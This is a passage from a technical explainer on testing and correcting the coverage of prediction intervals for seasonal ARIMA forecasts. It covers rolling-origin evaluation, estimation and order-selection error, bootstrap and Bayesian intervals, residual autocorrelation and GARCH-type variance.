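It matters whether the interval is too narrow or the forecast is biased, because widening the interval is a poor way to correct a forecast that is always too low. With seasonal ARIMA, however, the bias is often temporary. If growth slows just after the forecast origin, every forecast for the coming year may be too high, and after the next turn they may all be too low. Over many origins, these errors cancel in the mean but add to the spread, so the intervals look too narrow. To detect the bias, one has to look at the errors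 from each origin separately.

### Testing from many origins

Residuals are a poor test of coverage because the coefficients were chosen to make them small. Chatfield cites neural networks fitted to the airline series whose one-step errors typically had a standard deviation about twice as large on new data as on the fitting data. Coverage should therefore be tested on data that were not used to fit the model.

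The simplest version withholds the last year or two and forecasts them from a single origin. Svetunkov (2025), in *Rolling Origin*, calls this fixed-origin evaluation and warns that an outlier or a shift in level can make a poor model look better than a more appropriate one. Rolling-origin evaluation repeats the exercise:

1. Fit the model to the data up to an origin $T$.
2. Compute intervals for months $T+1$ to $T+h$.
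3. Compare them with the outcomes, keeping the results for each horizon separate.
4. Move the origin forward and start again.

Williams and Goodman tried this idea in 1971 on monthly counts of business telephone lines, refitting their model after each new observation. Chatfield thinks few forecasters followed them because of the computing it required. Software now does the record-keeping. *conformalForecast* (2026), for instance, describes an R package that stores the forecasts, errors and interval limits by horizon and by the month they refer to.

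The analyst still has to choose how much history each fit may use. An expanding window keeps all the earlier data, so later origins have longer histories. A rolling window keeps only a fixed number of recent observations, which helps if the series has changed. But simulations by Ebrahim and colleagues showed that with a window of 24 months, AutoARIMA may not detect the seasonality at all. The analyst should also reselect the model orders at each origin. If they are picked once, using the whole series, each test forecast benefits from data after its own origin, and the measured coverage will tend to be too high.

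Rolling origins produce fewer independent results than intervals. With 36 monthly origins and horizons of 1 to 12 months, there are 432 intervals, but they are for only 47 different months. Under the airline model with the rounded coefficients used above, twelve-month forecasts from neighbouring origins share eleven of their twelve shocks, and their errors have a correlation of 0.85.

### How far coverage can stray by chance

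A correct 95% interval tested on twelve independent outcomes has about a 2% chance of three or more misses, so three misses would be fairly strong evidence against the interval. An absence of misses is much weaker evidence that it is wide enough. In the same test, an interval that is 20% too narrow, with 88% coverage, still has a 58% chance of missing at most once and only a 16% chance of missing three or more times.

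The standard error of observed coverage for $n$ independent outcomes is $\sqrt{c(1-c)/n}$, where $c$ is the true coverage. For a correct 95% interval, this is 6.3 percentage points with 12 outcomes, 2.2 with 100 and 0.7 with 1,000.

Forecast errors from a single origin are correlated. If they were perfectly correlated, a correct 95% interval would miss all twelve months of the test year 5% of the time and none of them otherwise, so the year would amount to a single observation. Real errors fall between perfect correlation and independence. Four misses in a row may be due to one surprise in March, and twelve hits may be due to a quiet year.

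Dependence also matters in long records. Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026), in *Conformal Coverage for Time Series*, simulated two processes in which large shocks tend to follow large shocks. They set the width of a 90% interval from one stretch of data, measured coverage on the next, and tested at the 5% level whether it differed from 90%. A test that ignored the dependence raised false alarms in 16% of runs for one process and 32% for the other, instead of the intended 5%. More data did not lower the rate for the second process, which was 31% with 512 outcomes and 32% with more than 500,000. The standard deviation of coverage was nearly twice what independence implies, so four outcomes carried about as much information as one independent outcome.

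Zhai and colleagues also examined a full year of hourly electricity demand in New England. The nominal 90% intervals covered 91.2% of the hours. If the hours were independent, a correct method's coverage would fall between 89.1% and 90.9% in 95% of years, so 91.2% would be a significant deviation. After allowing for dependence, they put the range at 84.4% to 93.5%. The range is this wide partly because the interval width was set from the previous year's errors, which seasonal ARIMA does not do in the same way. Even so, 8,760 hourly outcomes were not enough to distinguish 90% coverage from 86%.

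Cutting the record into blocks and measuring how much coverage varies between them can give a more reliable standard error. The blocks must be long enough to contain most of the dependence, which leaves few of them in a short series. With 512 observations, tests based on this method and the normal distribution still gave false alarms in 11% and 13% of simulated runs. A version of Student's $t$ distribution that allows for the small number of blocks reduced those rates to 5% and 6%.

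For monthly data, the practical way to check coverage is usually to pool many series. *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting* (Sabashvili, 2026) uses more than 3,000 monthly sales series. Pooling averages out random variation in individual series, but not the effects of events that affect all of them. If a recession falls in the test year, thousands of sales series can fall outside their intervals on the same side, and a standard error for coverage that assumes independent series would be far too small.

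### Coverage on average and coverage in July

A model's 95% intervals can cover 95% of outcomes overall and still be too narrow every July. Average, or marginal, coverage is the share of all outcomes that fall inside the intervals. Conditional coverage is the share in given circumstances, such as a particular month, a particular horizon or a period of high volatility.

In an invented series, the errors have a standard deviation of 1 in half of the months and 2 in the other half. An interval of constant width that covers 95% overall extends 3.3 on either side of the forecast. It covers 99.9% of outcomes in the quiet months and 90% in the volatile ones. Intervals that follow the changing spread have the same average coverage, but their mean width is 5.9 instead of 6.6. The constant interval's expected score is 18% worse, so the interval score can reveal a fault even when average coverage is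 correct.

Errors can also cancel, so that average coverage is almost correct even though every forecast is wrong. Gneiting and colleagues discuss Thomas Hamill's example of a forecaster who assigns each task at random to one of three students. One student's forecasts are half a standard deviation too high, another's are half a standard deviation too low, and the third's are centred correctly but 30% too spread out. By the formula above, their 95% intervals cover 92%, 92% and 99% of outcomes, or 94.4% overall.

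Real forecasts show similar swings in coverage. Cho and Matteson (2026), in *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals*, measured the coverage of 80% intervals from three time-series foundation models for daily bike rentals, using windows of 100 consecutive forecasts. Coverage rose and fell with the seasons and dropped below 60% in some periods. Errors were largest in summer, when demand peaks. If the 100 outcomes in a window were independent, the standard error would be 4 percentage points. Even if dependence doubled that, a drop of 20 points would be hard to explain by chance.

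Cho and Matteson summarise such swings with the root mean square, across windows, of the difference between coverage and the nominal level. Even a perfect 80% interval would give about 4 percentage points with windows of 100 independent outcomes, so only the excess over that indicates a problem with the forecasts.

Averaging over horizons can hide problems too. Sabashvili averages each series' coverage over all twelve monthly horizons, then over the series. The result would be 90% whether every horizon had 90% coverage or coverage fell steadily from 98% at one month to 82% at twelve. The difference would matter to someone who orders stock a year ahead.

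Economists have developed formal tests of conditional coverage. Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating Interval Forecasts*, objected that most earlier work checked only average coverage, implicitly assuming constant error variance even where this was clearly false. One of his tests treats hits and misses as a Markov chain and checks whether a miss is more likely after a miss than after a hit. If it is, the intervals are reacting too slowly to changes in volatility.

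The Markov-chain test for clustered misses can fail on seasonal data. Clements and Taylor (2003), in *Evaluating interval forecasts of high-frequency financial data*, showed that it is inappropriate when the error variance follows a repeating cycle, and considered a regression-based test instead. If intervals for monthly sales are too narrow only in December, the misses are at least twelve months apart, and a test that compares neighbouring months will not detect clustering. A regression of the misses on the calendar month can reveal the pattern.

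A test of an interval's coverage in December needs enough Decembers. Ten years of monthly data contain ten, and a correct 95% interval has a 60% chance of covering them all. Even an interval with only 80% coverage in December would do so 11% of the time. Grouping the months into peak and off-peak, or pooling Decembers across similar series, gives the test more observations.

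## How much width is lost by treating the fitted model as the true one?

Even if a series follows a seasonal ARIMA process with Gaussian shocks, its standard 95% intervals will usually cover less than 95% of outcomes. These are plug-in intervals, computed as if the estimated coefficients, $\sigma$ and orders were the true ones. With ten years of monthly data, errors in the estimated coefficients typically lower coverage by about one percentage point. The loss is larger in short series and in series close to needing another difference, and choosing the orders from the data adds to it.

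### What the formula leaves out

A forecast of next July's passengers can be wrong for four reasons. Unexpected events will move passenger numbers between now and July. The coefficients of −0.40 and −0.56 are estimates from 144 months, and another 144 months of the same process would have given different ones. The airline model may have the wrong orders. And the process may change, for example if a fuel crisis makes flying much more expensive.

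The standard formula multiplies the sum of the squared psi weights by $\sigma^2$, so it measures only the uncertainty from future shocks. Free Range Stats' *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (2016) contrasts this with ordinary regression, where the usual intervals also allow for errors in the estimated coefficients. ARIMA models have no equally simple formula for those errors, because the forecast depends non-linearly on the coefficients.

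### Why residuals are smaller than future errors

The simplest case is a series of independent shocks with variance $\sigma^2$ around a constant mean, which the forecaster estimates by the average of $n$ observations. The average minimizes the total squared distance to those observations, so they lie closer to it than to the true mean, and the mean square of the residuals is about $\sigma^2(1-1/n)$. A new observation did not influence the average, so its forecast error combines its own shock with the error in the average and has variance $\sigma^2(1+1/n)$.

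Each further coefficient has roughly the same effect. With $k$ coefficients,

$$\text{residual mean square} \approx \sigma^2\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right), \qquad \text{variance of the next forecast error} \approx \sigma^2\left(1+\frac{k}{n}\right).$$

Here $n$ is the number of observations left after differencing. Four years of monthly data leave only 35, because one ordinary and one seasonal difference use up 13 months. A $(1,1,1)(1,1,1)_{12}$ model has four coefficients, so the residual mean square is about $0.89\sigma^2$ and the variance of the next error about $1.11\sigma^2$. An interval based on the residuals is then 11% too narrow, and a nominal 95% interval covers about 92% of outcomes. The same calculation for other lengths gives:

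| Months of data | Left after differencing | Coverage with 2 coefficients | Coverage with 4 coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 23 | 92.8% | 90.0% |
| 48 | 35 | 93.6% | 91.9% |
| 72 | 59 | 94.2% | 93.3% |
| 144 | 131 | 94.6% | 94.3% |

The degrees-of-freedom correction divides the sum of squared residuals by $n-k$, as R does. It corrects for the shrunken residuals but not for the error in the coefficients. In the 48-month example it raises coverage from 92% to about 94%. The estimate of $\sigma$ also varies from sample to sample, which lowers both figures by about one point. Replacing the multiplier 1.96 with 2.04, from Student's $t$ distribution, allows for that variation.

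The table applies to forecasts one month ahead. At longer horizons, an error in a coefficient also changes the psi weights. In the airline model with rounded coefficients, 60% of a shock stays in the level. If the forecaster estimates 50% instead, the interval for month 12 is 13% too narrow and covers 91%. If the estimate is 70%, the interval is 14% too wide and covers 97%. The average of the two coverages is just over 94%, below the nominal 95%, because narrowing an interval loses more coverage than widening it by a similar amount gains.

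### Drawing the coefficients at random

A Bayesian interval allows for estimation error by treating the coefficients and $\sigma$ as uncertain quantities with a probability distribution. Snyder, Ord and Koehler (1997), in *Prediction Intervals for ARIMA Models*, compute one by simulation:

1. Draw a value of $\sigma^2$ from a distribution based on its estimate.
2. Given that value, draw a set of coefficients from a Gaussian distribution centred on the estimates. Values that the model does not allow have to be adjusted, for instance by setting a negative smoothing parameter to zero.
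3. Simulate future paths of the series from these values, with Gaussian shocks.
4. Repeat many times and, at each horizon, discard the 5% of simulated values furthest from the point forecast. The remaining values give the 95% interval.

Snyder and colleagues tested the method on series simulated from additive Holt–Winters, which has seasonal swings of constant size and is equivalent to a seasonal ARIMA model. They forecast up to two years ahead and compared its intervals with plug-in intervals and with an approximation that allows for errors in the smoothing parameters but not in $\sigma$. The table shows coverage as a percentage of the nominal level (100 would be correct), averaged over all horizons and nominal levels of 90%, 95% and 99%.

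| Length of series | Plug-in | Allowing for errors in the smoothing parameters | Allowing for errors in $\sigma$ as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 quarters | 68 | 84 | 89 |
| 36 quarters | 83 | 89 | 91 |
| 72 quarters | 92 | 95 | 95 |
| 36 months | 76 | 83 | 96 |
| 72 months | 90 | 93 | 95 |

At the 95% level, plug-in intervals covered an average of 76% of outcomes in quarterly series and 78% in monthly series. Bayesian intervals covered 86% and 90%. A minority of very poor cases pulled the plug-in averages down, and median plug-in coverage was roughly 85% for both kinds of series.

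These losses are much larger than the rule above gives for three smoothing parameters. A likely reason is that the starting level, growth rate and seasonal figures were also estimated from the data, which makes 16 fitted numbers in a monthly series instead of 3. With 36 months, the rule then gives coverage of about 78% instead of 93%. The results for 36 months fit this explanation, since most of the improvement came from allowing for error in the estimate of $\sigma$. Seasonal ARIMA software removes the starting figures by differencing and does not count the 13 lost months in $n$, so it should lose less coverage than these plug-in intervals did.

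Helske and Nyblom (2015), in *Improved Frequentist Prediction Intervals for Autoregressive Models by Simulation*, studied non-seasonal autoregressions, where the one-step correction needs no simulation. They borrowed the interval from ordinary regression:

$$\hat y_{T+1|T} \pm t\,s\sqrt{1 + x'(X'X)^{-1}x}.$$

The matrix $X$ contains a column of ones and the lagged values used in the fit, $x$ contains the values used for the new forecast, and $s$ is the residual standard deviation after the degrees-of-freedom correction. The term after the 1 allows for errors in the coefficients. Its average over the fitting data is $k/n$, as in the rule above. It is larger when the latest values are unusual, because an error in a coefficient then changes the forecast more.

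In their simulations with 30 observations and one autoregressive coefficient, nominal 90% plug-in intervals covered less than 88% of outcomes one step ahead. The corrected intervals covered close to 90%, and still 89.4% when the coefficient was 0.9. Each figure comes from 50,000 simulated series.

For longer horizons, Helske and Nyblom draw $\sigma$ and the coefficients at random, much as Snyder and colleagues do, but Helske and Nyblom do not simulate the future shocks. For each draw, they calculate the probability that the outcome falls below a given limit. They then average these probabilities over the draws and choose the limits at which the average is 5% and 95%. This takes less computing than simulating the shocks and is more precise.

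They applied the method to annual economic growth in the United Kingdom and Spain, using data from 1962 to 2001 to forecast the following ten years. They then estimated the intervals' coverage by simulating series from the two fitted models. For the British model, with a coefficient of 0.35, nominal 90% plug-in intervals covered about 88% of outcomes at both one and ten years. For the Spanish model, with a coefficient of 0.65, the plug-in intervals covered 88% at one year but only 85% at ten. The Bayesian intervals' coverage stayed between 89% and 91%.

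The choice of prior, the distribution assumed for the coefficients before seeing the data, can matter in a single series. The upper limit for Spanish growth after ten years was 7.5% with the plug-in method and 8.0% with a uniform prior, which gives all coefficient values equal weight. With Jeffreys's prior, another standard choice, it was 9.8%. Helske and Nyblom preferred the uniform prior because the first Spanish observation was far from the average and had too much influence under Jeffreys's prior.

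None of these intervals contained the 2009 collapse in growth. The British interval would have needed a nominal level of 99.84% to include it, and the Spanish one 99.22%. Allowing for estimation error with the uniform prior widened the ten-year intervals by 8% and 15%, far too little to cover a financial crisis.

The loss is largest near a unit root, where the series returns to its mean so slowly that it almost needs another difference. Least squares tends to underestimate a high autoregressive coefficient in short samples. If the true value is 0.95, the average estimate from 40 observations is around 0.85. Shocks then fade faster in the fitted model than in the actual series, and the model's interval twelve steps ahead is 30% too narrow. Even with a correct point forecast, a nominal 95% interval would cover only 83% of outcomes.

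Drawing coefficients from a distribution centred on an estimate that is too low does not fully correct this. Helske and Nyblom found that coverage in such cases stayed below the nominal level at longer horizons, although it was much better than with plug-in intervals. Clements and Taylor (2001), in *Bootstrapping prediction intervals for autoregressive models*, try to reduce the bias as well as allow for uncertainty in the coefficients.

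### Refitting the model to artificial histories

Bootstrap methods measure estimation error by fitting the model again and again to artificial data. The version in Pascual, Romo and Ruiz, in *Effects of parameter estimation on prediction densities*, works for seasonal ARIMA models:

1. Fit the model and shift its residuals so that they average zero.
2. Build an artificial history as long as the real one. Start from the first real observations and run the fitted recursion forward, drawing each shock at random from the residuals.
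3. Fit the same model to the artificial history to get a new set of coefficients.
4. Forecast from the end of the real series with the new coefficients, again drawing the future shocks from the residuals.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 about a thousand times. The 2.5% and 97.5% points of the simulated values at each horizon are the interval's limits.

The new coefficients vary between artificial histories roughly as estimates would vary between real samples. The method also does not assume Gaussian shocks, since the shocks have the same distribution as the residuals.

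To isolate the effect of estimation, Pascual and colleagues also ran a shorter version that keeps the original coefficients and only resamples the future shocks. They simulated 1,000 series from an airline model with Gaussian shocks and moving-average coefficients of −0.33 and −0.82. With 120 months of data, the 95% intervals had the following coverage:

| Months ahead | Standard formula | Resampled shocks, original coefficients | Resampled shocks, refitted coefficients |
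|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.0% | 95.1% | 95.3% |
| 12 | 95.5% | 94.1% | 94.6% |
| 24 | 96.4% | 94.6% | 95.8% |

Refitting the coefficients added 0.1 percentage points of coverage one month ahead, 0.5 a year ahead and 1.2 two years ahead. With 240 months of data, it added 0.7 points two years ahead. These small differences are the clearest measurement here of how much coverage is lost by treating estimated coefficients as the true ones in a seasonal ARIMA model with known orders.

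The standard formula loses no width in this experiment, which is surprising for a plug-in interval. Its one-month intervals were 8% wider than the true ones, so the estimates of $\sigma$ must have been too high. The estimation method may be responsible, because it sets the unknown shocks before the start of the data to zero. With a seasonal coefficient of −0.82, 82% of each missing shock ends up in the residual for the same month one year later, and 67% in the residual two years later. By a rough calculation, this would widen the intervals by 10% with 120 months of data and 5% with 240, compared with 8% and 5% in the experiment. Programs that maximise the exact likelihood avoid the problem, so their plug-in intervals would probably cover slightly less than 95%.

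Pascual and colleagues fitted an airline model to 165 months of the Italian index of industrial production, after removing the effects of several outliers. The bootstrap and standard intervals for the next 24 months were almost the same.

Bootstrap intervals can also cover too little in short series. In another experiment, with 25 observations from a non-seasonal model with one autoregressive and one moving-average term, the nominal 95% bootstrap intervals covered 92.7% of outcomes one step ahead. The standard formula did equally well. Refitting allows for errors in the coefficients, but the bootstrap still draws its shocks from the residuals, which are too small. An earlier bootstrap by Thombs and Schucany rescales the residuals before drawing from them. The R package in *pintervals* (2026) instead draws from errors on held-out data, which requires the held-out period to be representative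 of the future.

Newer work applies the same idea to other models. *A Projection-Based ARIMA Framework for Nonlinear Dynamics* (2025) refits a variant of seasonal ARIMA to each bootstrap sample and adds a resampled shock. *Prediction intervals for quantile autoregression* (2025) combines the bootstrap with estimates of individual quantiles, and reports better coverage in simulations than existing methods for such models. Betty Chu and Cathy Chen's *Robust Prediction Intervals for Time Series Forecasting*, which EconPapers lists in the 2026 volume of the *Journal of Forecasting*, combines bootstrap and Bayesian methods.

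### When estimation error is negligible

Many forecasters have considered errors in the coefficients too small to matter. Chatfield argues that their effect on coverage shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ and is usually much smaller than the effects of a wrong model or of outliers. He therefore considers it adequate in most cases to put the estimates into the standard formula, except for series with fewer than about 50 observations, especially when the model has many coefficients and the horizon is long.

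Simulations support him for series of moderate length. Wiley simulated a model with two moving-average terms, Gaussian shocks and 100 observations, and the nominal 95% intervals had 94.0% to 95.0% coverage at horizons of one to seven steps. Helske and Nyblom found almost no loss ten steps ahead with 100 observations and an autoregressive coefficient of 0.5. For a year of hourly electricity demand, with thousands of observations and only a few coefficients, the loss would be too small to measure.

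Monthly and quarterly business series are often much shorter. Five years of monthly sales leave 47 observations after both differences, which is below Chatfield's threshold. Strong persistence can make the loss substantial in somewhat longer series too. Helske and Nyblom could not give a simple minimum length, because the loss also depends on the horizon and on the number and values of the coefficients. They suggest using their correction by default for autoregressions, since it takes little computing and rarely does worse than the plug-in method.

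The presence of larger errors is a weak reason to leave out estimation error, because the errors add up. Helske and Nyblom also cite a warning by the econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry that estimation error may do more damage when the model is also wrong.

### When the data also choose the orders

All the coverage figures so far are for models with the correct orders. In practice the forecaster or the software has to choose the orders, and often chooses wrongly. *How poorly does my forecast perform under a wrong ARIMA model?* (González Sopeña, Dasgupta and colleagues) cites a test in which one selection method found the right orders only 34% of the time, given 50 observations from a model with one autoregressive and two moving-average terms. AutoARIMA can also miss the seasonality altogether in short series, as it did in Ebrahim and colleagues' simulations with 24 months of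 history.

Free Range Stats measured the effect on the intervals by simulating 10,000 series of 100 observations from a non-seasonal $(1,1,1)$ model, fitting models to the first 90 observations and forecasting the last 10. When the correct orders were supplied, the 80% and 95% intervals covered only slightly less than they should. When AutoARIMA chose the orders, coverage was noticeably lower, and the gap grew with the horizon.

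The post suggests that the choice of differencing is probably the main cause, which is plausible because differencing determines the intervals' long-run width. AutoARIMA can make the intervals too wide or too narrow, but, as with errors in the coefficients, the wide ones do not make up for the narrow ones. Choosing the best fit among many candidates also makes the residuals look better than they should, a bias that Chatfield, following Picard and Cook, calls the optimism principle.

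González Sopeña and colleagues separate the extra squared error due to wrong orders from that due to estimation. They first fit the wrong model to a very long simulated series, which gives the best coefficients that model can have. Any extra squared error that remains comes from the wrong orders. They then fit the same model to a short series, and the further increase in error comes from estimation.

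In one example, the true model has an autoregressive coefficient of 0.8 and a moving-average coefficient of −0.3, and the forecaster has 100 observations. The extra squared error one step ahead, as a percentage of the unavoidable error, was:

| Fitted model | From wrong orders | From estimation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct orders | 0 | 1.7% |
| Autoregressive term only | 3.1% | 1.1% |
| Moving-average term only | 25.4% | 1.0% |

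With 1,000 observations, the loss from estimating the parameters almost disappeared, while the loss from using the wrong orders stayed about the same. More data reduce the second loss only if they help the forecaster choose a better model.

They also simulated traffic counts at 15-minute intervals from a $(2,0,1)(0,1,1)_{96}$ model, where 96 intervals make up a day. Each fit used 500 observations, just over five days, and the forecasts went up to 90 minutes ahead. Adding an unnecessary seasonal autoregressive term did little harm. Leaving out the ordinary moving-average term raised the squared error considerably, and leaving out the second autoregressive term raised it even more. Extra terms did reduce accuracy when they fitted purely autoregressive models to the earlier example. Four terms were enough to approximate the true process, and each further term only added estimation error.

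A wrong model can have a larger squared error and still give adequate coverage, because its residuals are larger too. Suppose the true process has one autoregressive coefficient of 0.8, but the forecaster fits a single moving-average term to unlimited data. González Sopeña and colleagues put the best moving-average coefficient at 0.64. The one-step-ahead error variance is then 52% higher than the true model's. The residual variance is higher by the same amount, so the interval is wider than necessary but still covers 95%.

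Two steps ahead, this fitted model forecasts the mean. The formula gives an error variance of $2.14\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the true shocks, but the series' actual variance around its mean is $2.78\sigma^2$. The nominal 95% interval therefore covers only about 91% of outcomes at this horizon and all longer ones. A check of one-step coverage would not reveal the problem.

The decomposition by González Sopeña and colleagues can only compare models with the same amount of differencing, so it leaves out the choice of how much to difference, which affects the width of long-range intervals most.

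A bootstrap can repeat the choice of orders as well as the estimation. Lu and Wang (2020), in *Bootstrap Prediction Interval for ARMA Models with Unknown Orders*, first fit a long autoregression and use its residuals to generate 1,000 artificial series. For each series, they use a bootstrap version of the AIC to select the orders from 36 combinations. They then run the usual bootstrap with every selected combination, using each as often as it was selected, so the final interval mixes forecasts from many models.

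For a model with one term of each kind and 100 observations, these 95% intervals covered 97.4% of simulated outcomes one step ahead, compared with 93.0% when the orders were chosen once and then kept fixed. With 25 observations, the figures were 98.7% and 91.9%. The higher coverage in the shorter series came with an interval 6.5 wide, when the correct width is 3.9. The test is also weak because Lu and Wang drew the outcomes from the fitted model instead of the true one, so errors in the estimated coefficients could not cause misses as they do in practice. The method is for stationary, non-seasonal series, so it does not account for the choice of differencing. *Predictive inference for discrete-valued time series* (2025) develops a bootstrap that allows for model choice in series of counts.

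The Bayesian counterpart is model averaging, which weights the forecasts of several models by how plausible each is given the data. Chatfield describes an example by David Draper, who compared ten econometric models for forecasting the 1990 oil price from data up to 1980. Only about 20% of the total forecast variance came from uncertainty about the future within the selected model. An interval based only on that 20% would be less than half as wide as one based on the total variance. The ten models often gave very different intervals for 1990, and none contained the actual price.

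## What happens to the intervals when the residuals misbehave?

A 95% interval can still cover about 95% of outcomes when the shocks are far from Gaussian. Coverage is much worse when the shocks are correlated or when the level of the series shifts after the forecast origin. If the variance changes over time, average coverage may fall only slightly while coverage in the volatile months falls a lot. To isolate each fault, we assume that the forecaster knows the coefficients and the rest of the model is correct.

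### Leftover autocorrelation

Suppose a forecaster fits a random walk to a series in which each monthly change tends to repeat half of the previous one. Neighbouring changes then have a correlation of 0.5, and changes two months apart have a correlation of 0.25. The random-walk formula adds up the variances of the future changes, which is correct only if they are uncorrelated. Positively correlated changes tend to go in the same direction, so their sum varies more. With a correlation of $\phi$ between neighbouring changes, the ratio of the true variance to the assumed one approaches

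$$\frac{1+\phi}{1-\phi} = \frac{1.5}{0.5} = 3$$

at long horizons. The formula therefore understates the spread by a factor of $\sqrt3$, or 1.73, and a nominal 95% interval covers about 74% of outcomes. The loss builds up with the horizon. Coverage is 95% one month ahead, 89% at two months and 77% at twelve, so a check of one-step coverage would find nothing wrong.

Negative correlation has the opposite effect. If $\phi$ is −0.5, long-horizon intervals are 1.73 times too wide and cover 99.9% of outcomes.

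The remedy is to add the missing term, here an autoregressive one, which turns the random walk into a $(1,1,0)$ model. In this model, a shock eventually moves the level by twice its original size, so the long-range intervals become wider. The one-month interval becomes 13% narrower because the model can now predict part of the next change.

Some forecasters make a similar mistake by using the random walk's variance formula, $h\sigma^2$, for other models. Chatfield warns that this approximation can be seriously wrong. For the airline model with coefficients of −0.4 and −0.6, it makes the 12-month interval 56% too wide and the 60-month interval 13% too narrow.

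The usual check for leftover autocorrelation is the Ljung–Box statistic,

$$Q = n(n+2)\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{r_k^2}{n-k},$$

where $r_k$ is the residuals' autocorrelation at lag $k$ and $K$ is the number of lags tested. The analyst compares $Q$ with a chi-squared distribution whose degrees of freedom are $K$ minus the number of autoregressive and moving-average coefficients. A 5% test should reject a correct model one time in twenty.

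The test can reject far more often in seasonal models. *Distribution of residual autocorrelations for multiplicative seasonal ARMA models* (2019) simulated 1,000 monthly series with one ordinary and one seasonal moving-average term, and fitted the correct model to each. The table gives the share of these correct models that a nominal 5% test rejected. In the last column, the variance of each shock depended on the size of the previous shock.

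| Observations | Lags tested | Independent shocks | Shocks with changing variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4 | 20.8% | 29.6% |
| 500 | 12 | 11.7% | 15.4% |
| 500 | 20 | 9.8% | 12.9% |
| 2,000 | 4 | 14.0% | 27.1% |
| 2,000 | 20 | 7.5% | 11.9% |

Part of the problem at four lags is probably that the test subtracts a degree of freedom for the seasonal coefficient, which has almost no influence on the autocorrelations at lags 1 to 4. This alone would raise the rejection rate to about 11%. *Diagnostic Checking in Multivariate ARMA Models With Dependent Errors* (2024) also reports rejection rates far from 5% with few lags, in models without a seasonal part. For monthly data, it is safer to test at least twelve lags, which also includes the seasonal lag.

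The 2019 simulations included a modified test that avoids estimating the autocorrelations' covariance matrix. Instead, it scales the autocorrelations by how much running sums calculated from the same data fluctuate, and it takes its critical values from a special table. With 500 observations and four lags, it rejected 4.7% of correct models when the shocks were independent and 3.6% when their variance changed. But it was sometimes worse than the standard test at detecting real faults. In series of 500 observations with changing variance, where the fitted model lacked an autoregressive term of 0.8, the modified test with 20 lags detected the error in 49% of series, while the standard test detected it in all of them. With four lags, the modified test detected it in 90%.

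The statistical significance of a residual autocorrelation is also a poor guide to how much it lowers coverage. With 60 observations, an autocorrelation of 0.2 is only about one and a half standard errors from zero. If it is real and the model is a random walk, long-range coverage is 89%. With a year of hourly data, an autocorrelation of 0.03 is clearly significant but would lower coverage by less than one percentage point.

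### Variance that depends on the month

If the shocks have a standard deviation of 1 in half of the months and 3 in the other half, a 95% interval based on the pooled standard deviation covers nearly 100% of outcomes in the quiet months and 86% in the volatile ones, or 93% on average.

Home building in the American Midwest is more variable in winter, when unusually harsh or mild weather can stop or speed up construction. Trimbur and Bell (2018), in *The Effects of Seasonal Heteroskedasticity in Time Series on Trend Estimation*, studied the logarithm of the region's monthly housing starts and treated December, January and February as high-variance months. Taking logs did not even out the variance, because logs help when the spread grows with the level, and here the spread is largest in winter, when housing starts are lowest.

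Their remedy, proposed by Bell in 2004, adds a separate noise term to the airline model:

$$y_t = Y_t + h_t\,u_t.$$

The extended model adds independent noise to the ordinary airline model, but only in the high-variance months. This widens the intervals for winter months. It also changes the forecasts made after a strange winter, because the added noise affects only the month in which it occurs. In the plain airline model with the rounded coefficients, 60% of a surprise in January carries over into February and March. In the extended model, the forecaster can attribute much of that surprise to the weather. Trimbur and Bell found that the very low figure for January 2014 pulled down the estimated trend in models with constant variance but had much less effect once they allowed for winter noise.

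We can test whether the extra noise is real by comparing the maximised likelihoods of the two models. The test statistic is twice the difference in log-likelihood, and its 5% critical value is 2.71, lower than the usual 3.84 because a variance cannot be negative. In data from 1989 to 2009, the statistic was 42.3 for the Midwest and 9.8 for the Northeast. It was 4.2 for the South and 0.2 for the West, where winters disrupt building less.

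The analyst also has to decide which months are noisy, and there are 4,096 ways to divide twelve months into two groups. Trimbur and Bell (2008), in *Seasonal Heteroskedasticity in Time Series Data*, start with equal variances and go through the calendar, moving each month to the other group if that lowers the AIC. They repeat this until no month moves. On data up to 1984, the search lowered the AIC by 59 points for Midwest housing starts, where it selected the expected winter months, and by 22 points for the West, where it selected a puzzling group that included April and August. Since the test on later data found no effect in the West, the improvement there was probably due to the search itself. Choosing the months on one part of the data and testing them on another, as Trimbur and Bell did, guards against mistaking such an improvement for a real effect.

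### Variance that comes in clusters

In other series, large shocks tend to follow large shocks, whatever the month. The standard description is a GARCH model (generalised autoregressive conditional heteroscedasticity), in which the variance depends on recent events:

$$\varepsilon_t = \sigma_t z_t, \qquad \sigma_t^2 = \omega + \alpha\,\varepsilon_{t-1}^2 + \beta\,\sigma_{t-1}^2.$$

Here $z_t$ is an independent shock with variance 1. The three coefficients are positive, and if $\alpha+\beta$ is below 1, the variance returns to a long-run average of $\omega/(1-\alpha-\beta)$. Each month, any gap from that average shrinks to $\alpha+\beta$ times its previous size.

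Suppose $\alpha+\beta$ is 0.9 and, after a turbulent spell, next month's variance is twice the average. A constant-variance 95% interval then covers 83% of outcomes next month. For a series with no autocorrelation, coverage rises to about 91% by the twelfth month. If next month's variance is instead half the average, after a calm spell, the interval for next month covers more than 99% of outcomes.

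The standard check for GARCH shocks applies the Ljung–Box statistic to the squared residuals. If large squares tend to follow large squares, the variance is changing. Testing the residuals themselves is unsuitable because GARCH shocks are uncorrelated. The simulations above show that these shocks make that test reject correct models, which may lead an analyst to add unnecessary terms. For a calendar pattern in the variance, it is simpler to compare the residuals' standard deviation month by month.

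With GARCH errors, the forecast error several steps ahead is no longer Gaussian, even if each $z_t$ is. Simulation avoids having to work out its distribution. *Simulation-based prediction intervals for ARIMA-GARCH models* gives a recipe in R, which amounts to the following:

1. Fit the seasonal ARIMA model and keep its residuals.
2. Fit a GARCH model to the residuals. This gives an estimate of $\sigma_t$ for every month and a distribution for $z_t$, such as a Gaussian or Student's $t$.
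3. Calculate next month's $\sigma$ from the last residual and the last $\sigma$. Draw a value of $z$ and multiply the two to get a simulated innovation.
4. Use that innovation to calculate the following month's $\sigma$, and continue to the end of the horizon.
5. Run the innovations through the seasonal ARIMA recursion, starting from the actual past observations and residuals.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 a thousand times. At each horizon, the 25th and 975th values in order of size are the limits of the 95% interval.

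Starting from the latest residuals makes the interval wider after a turbulent month and narrower after a calm one. Fitting the two models separately gives consistent coefficients, but the reported standard errors are wrong.

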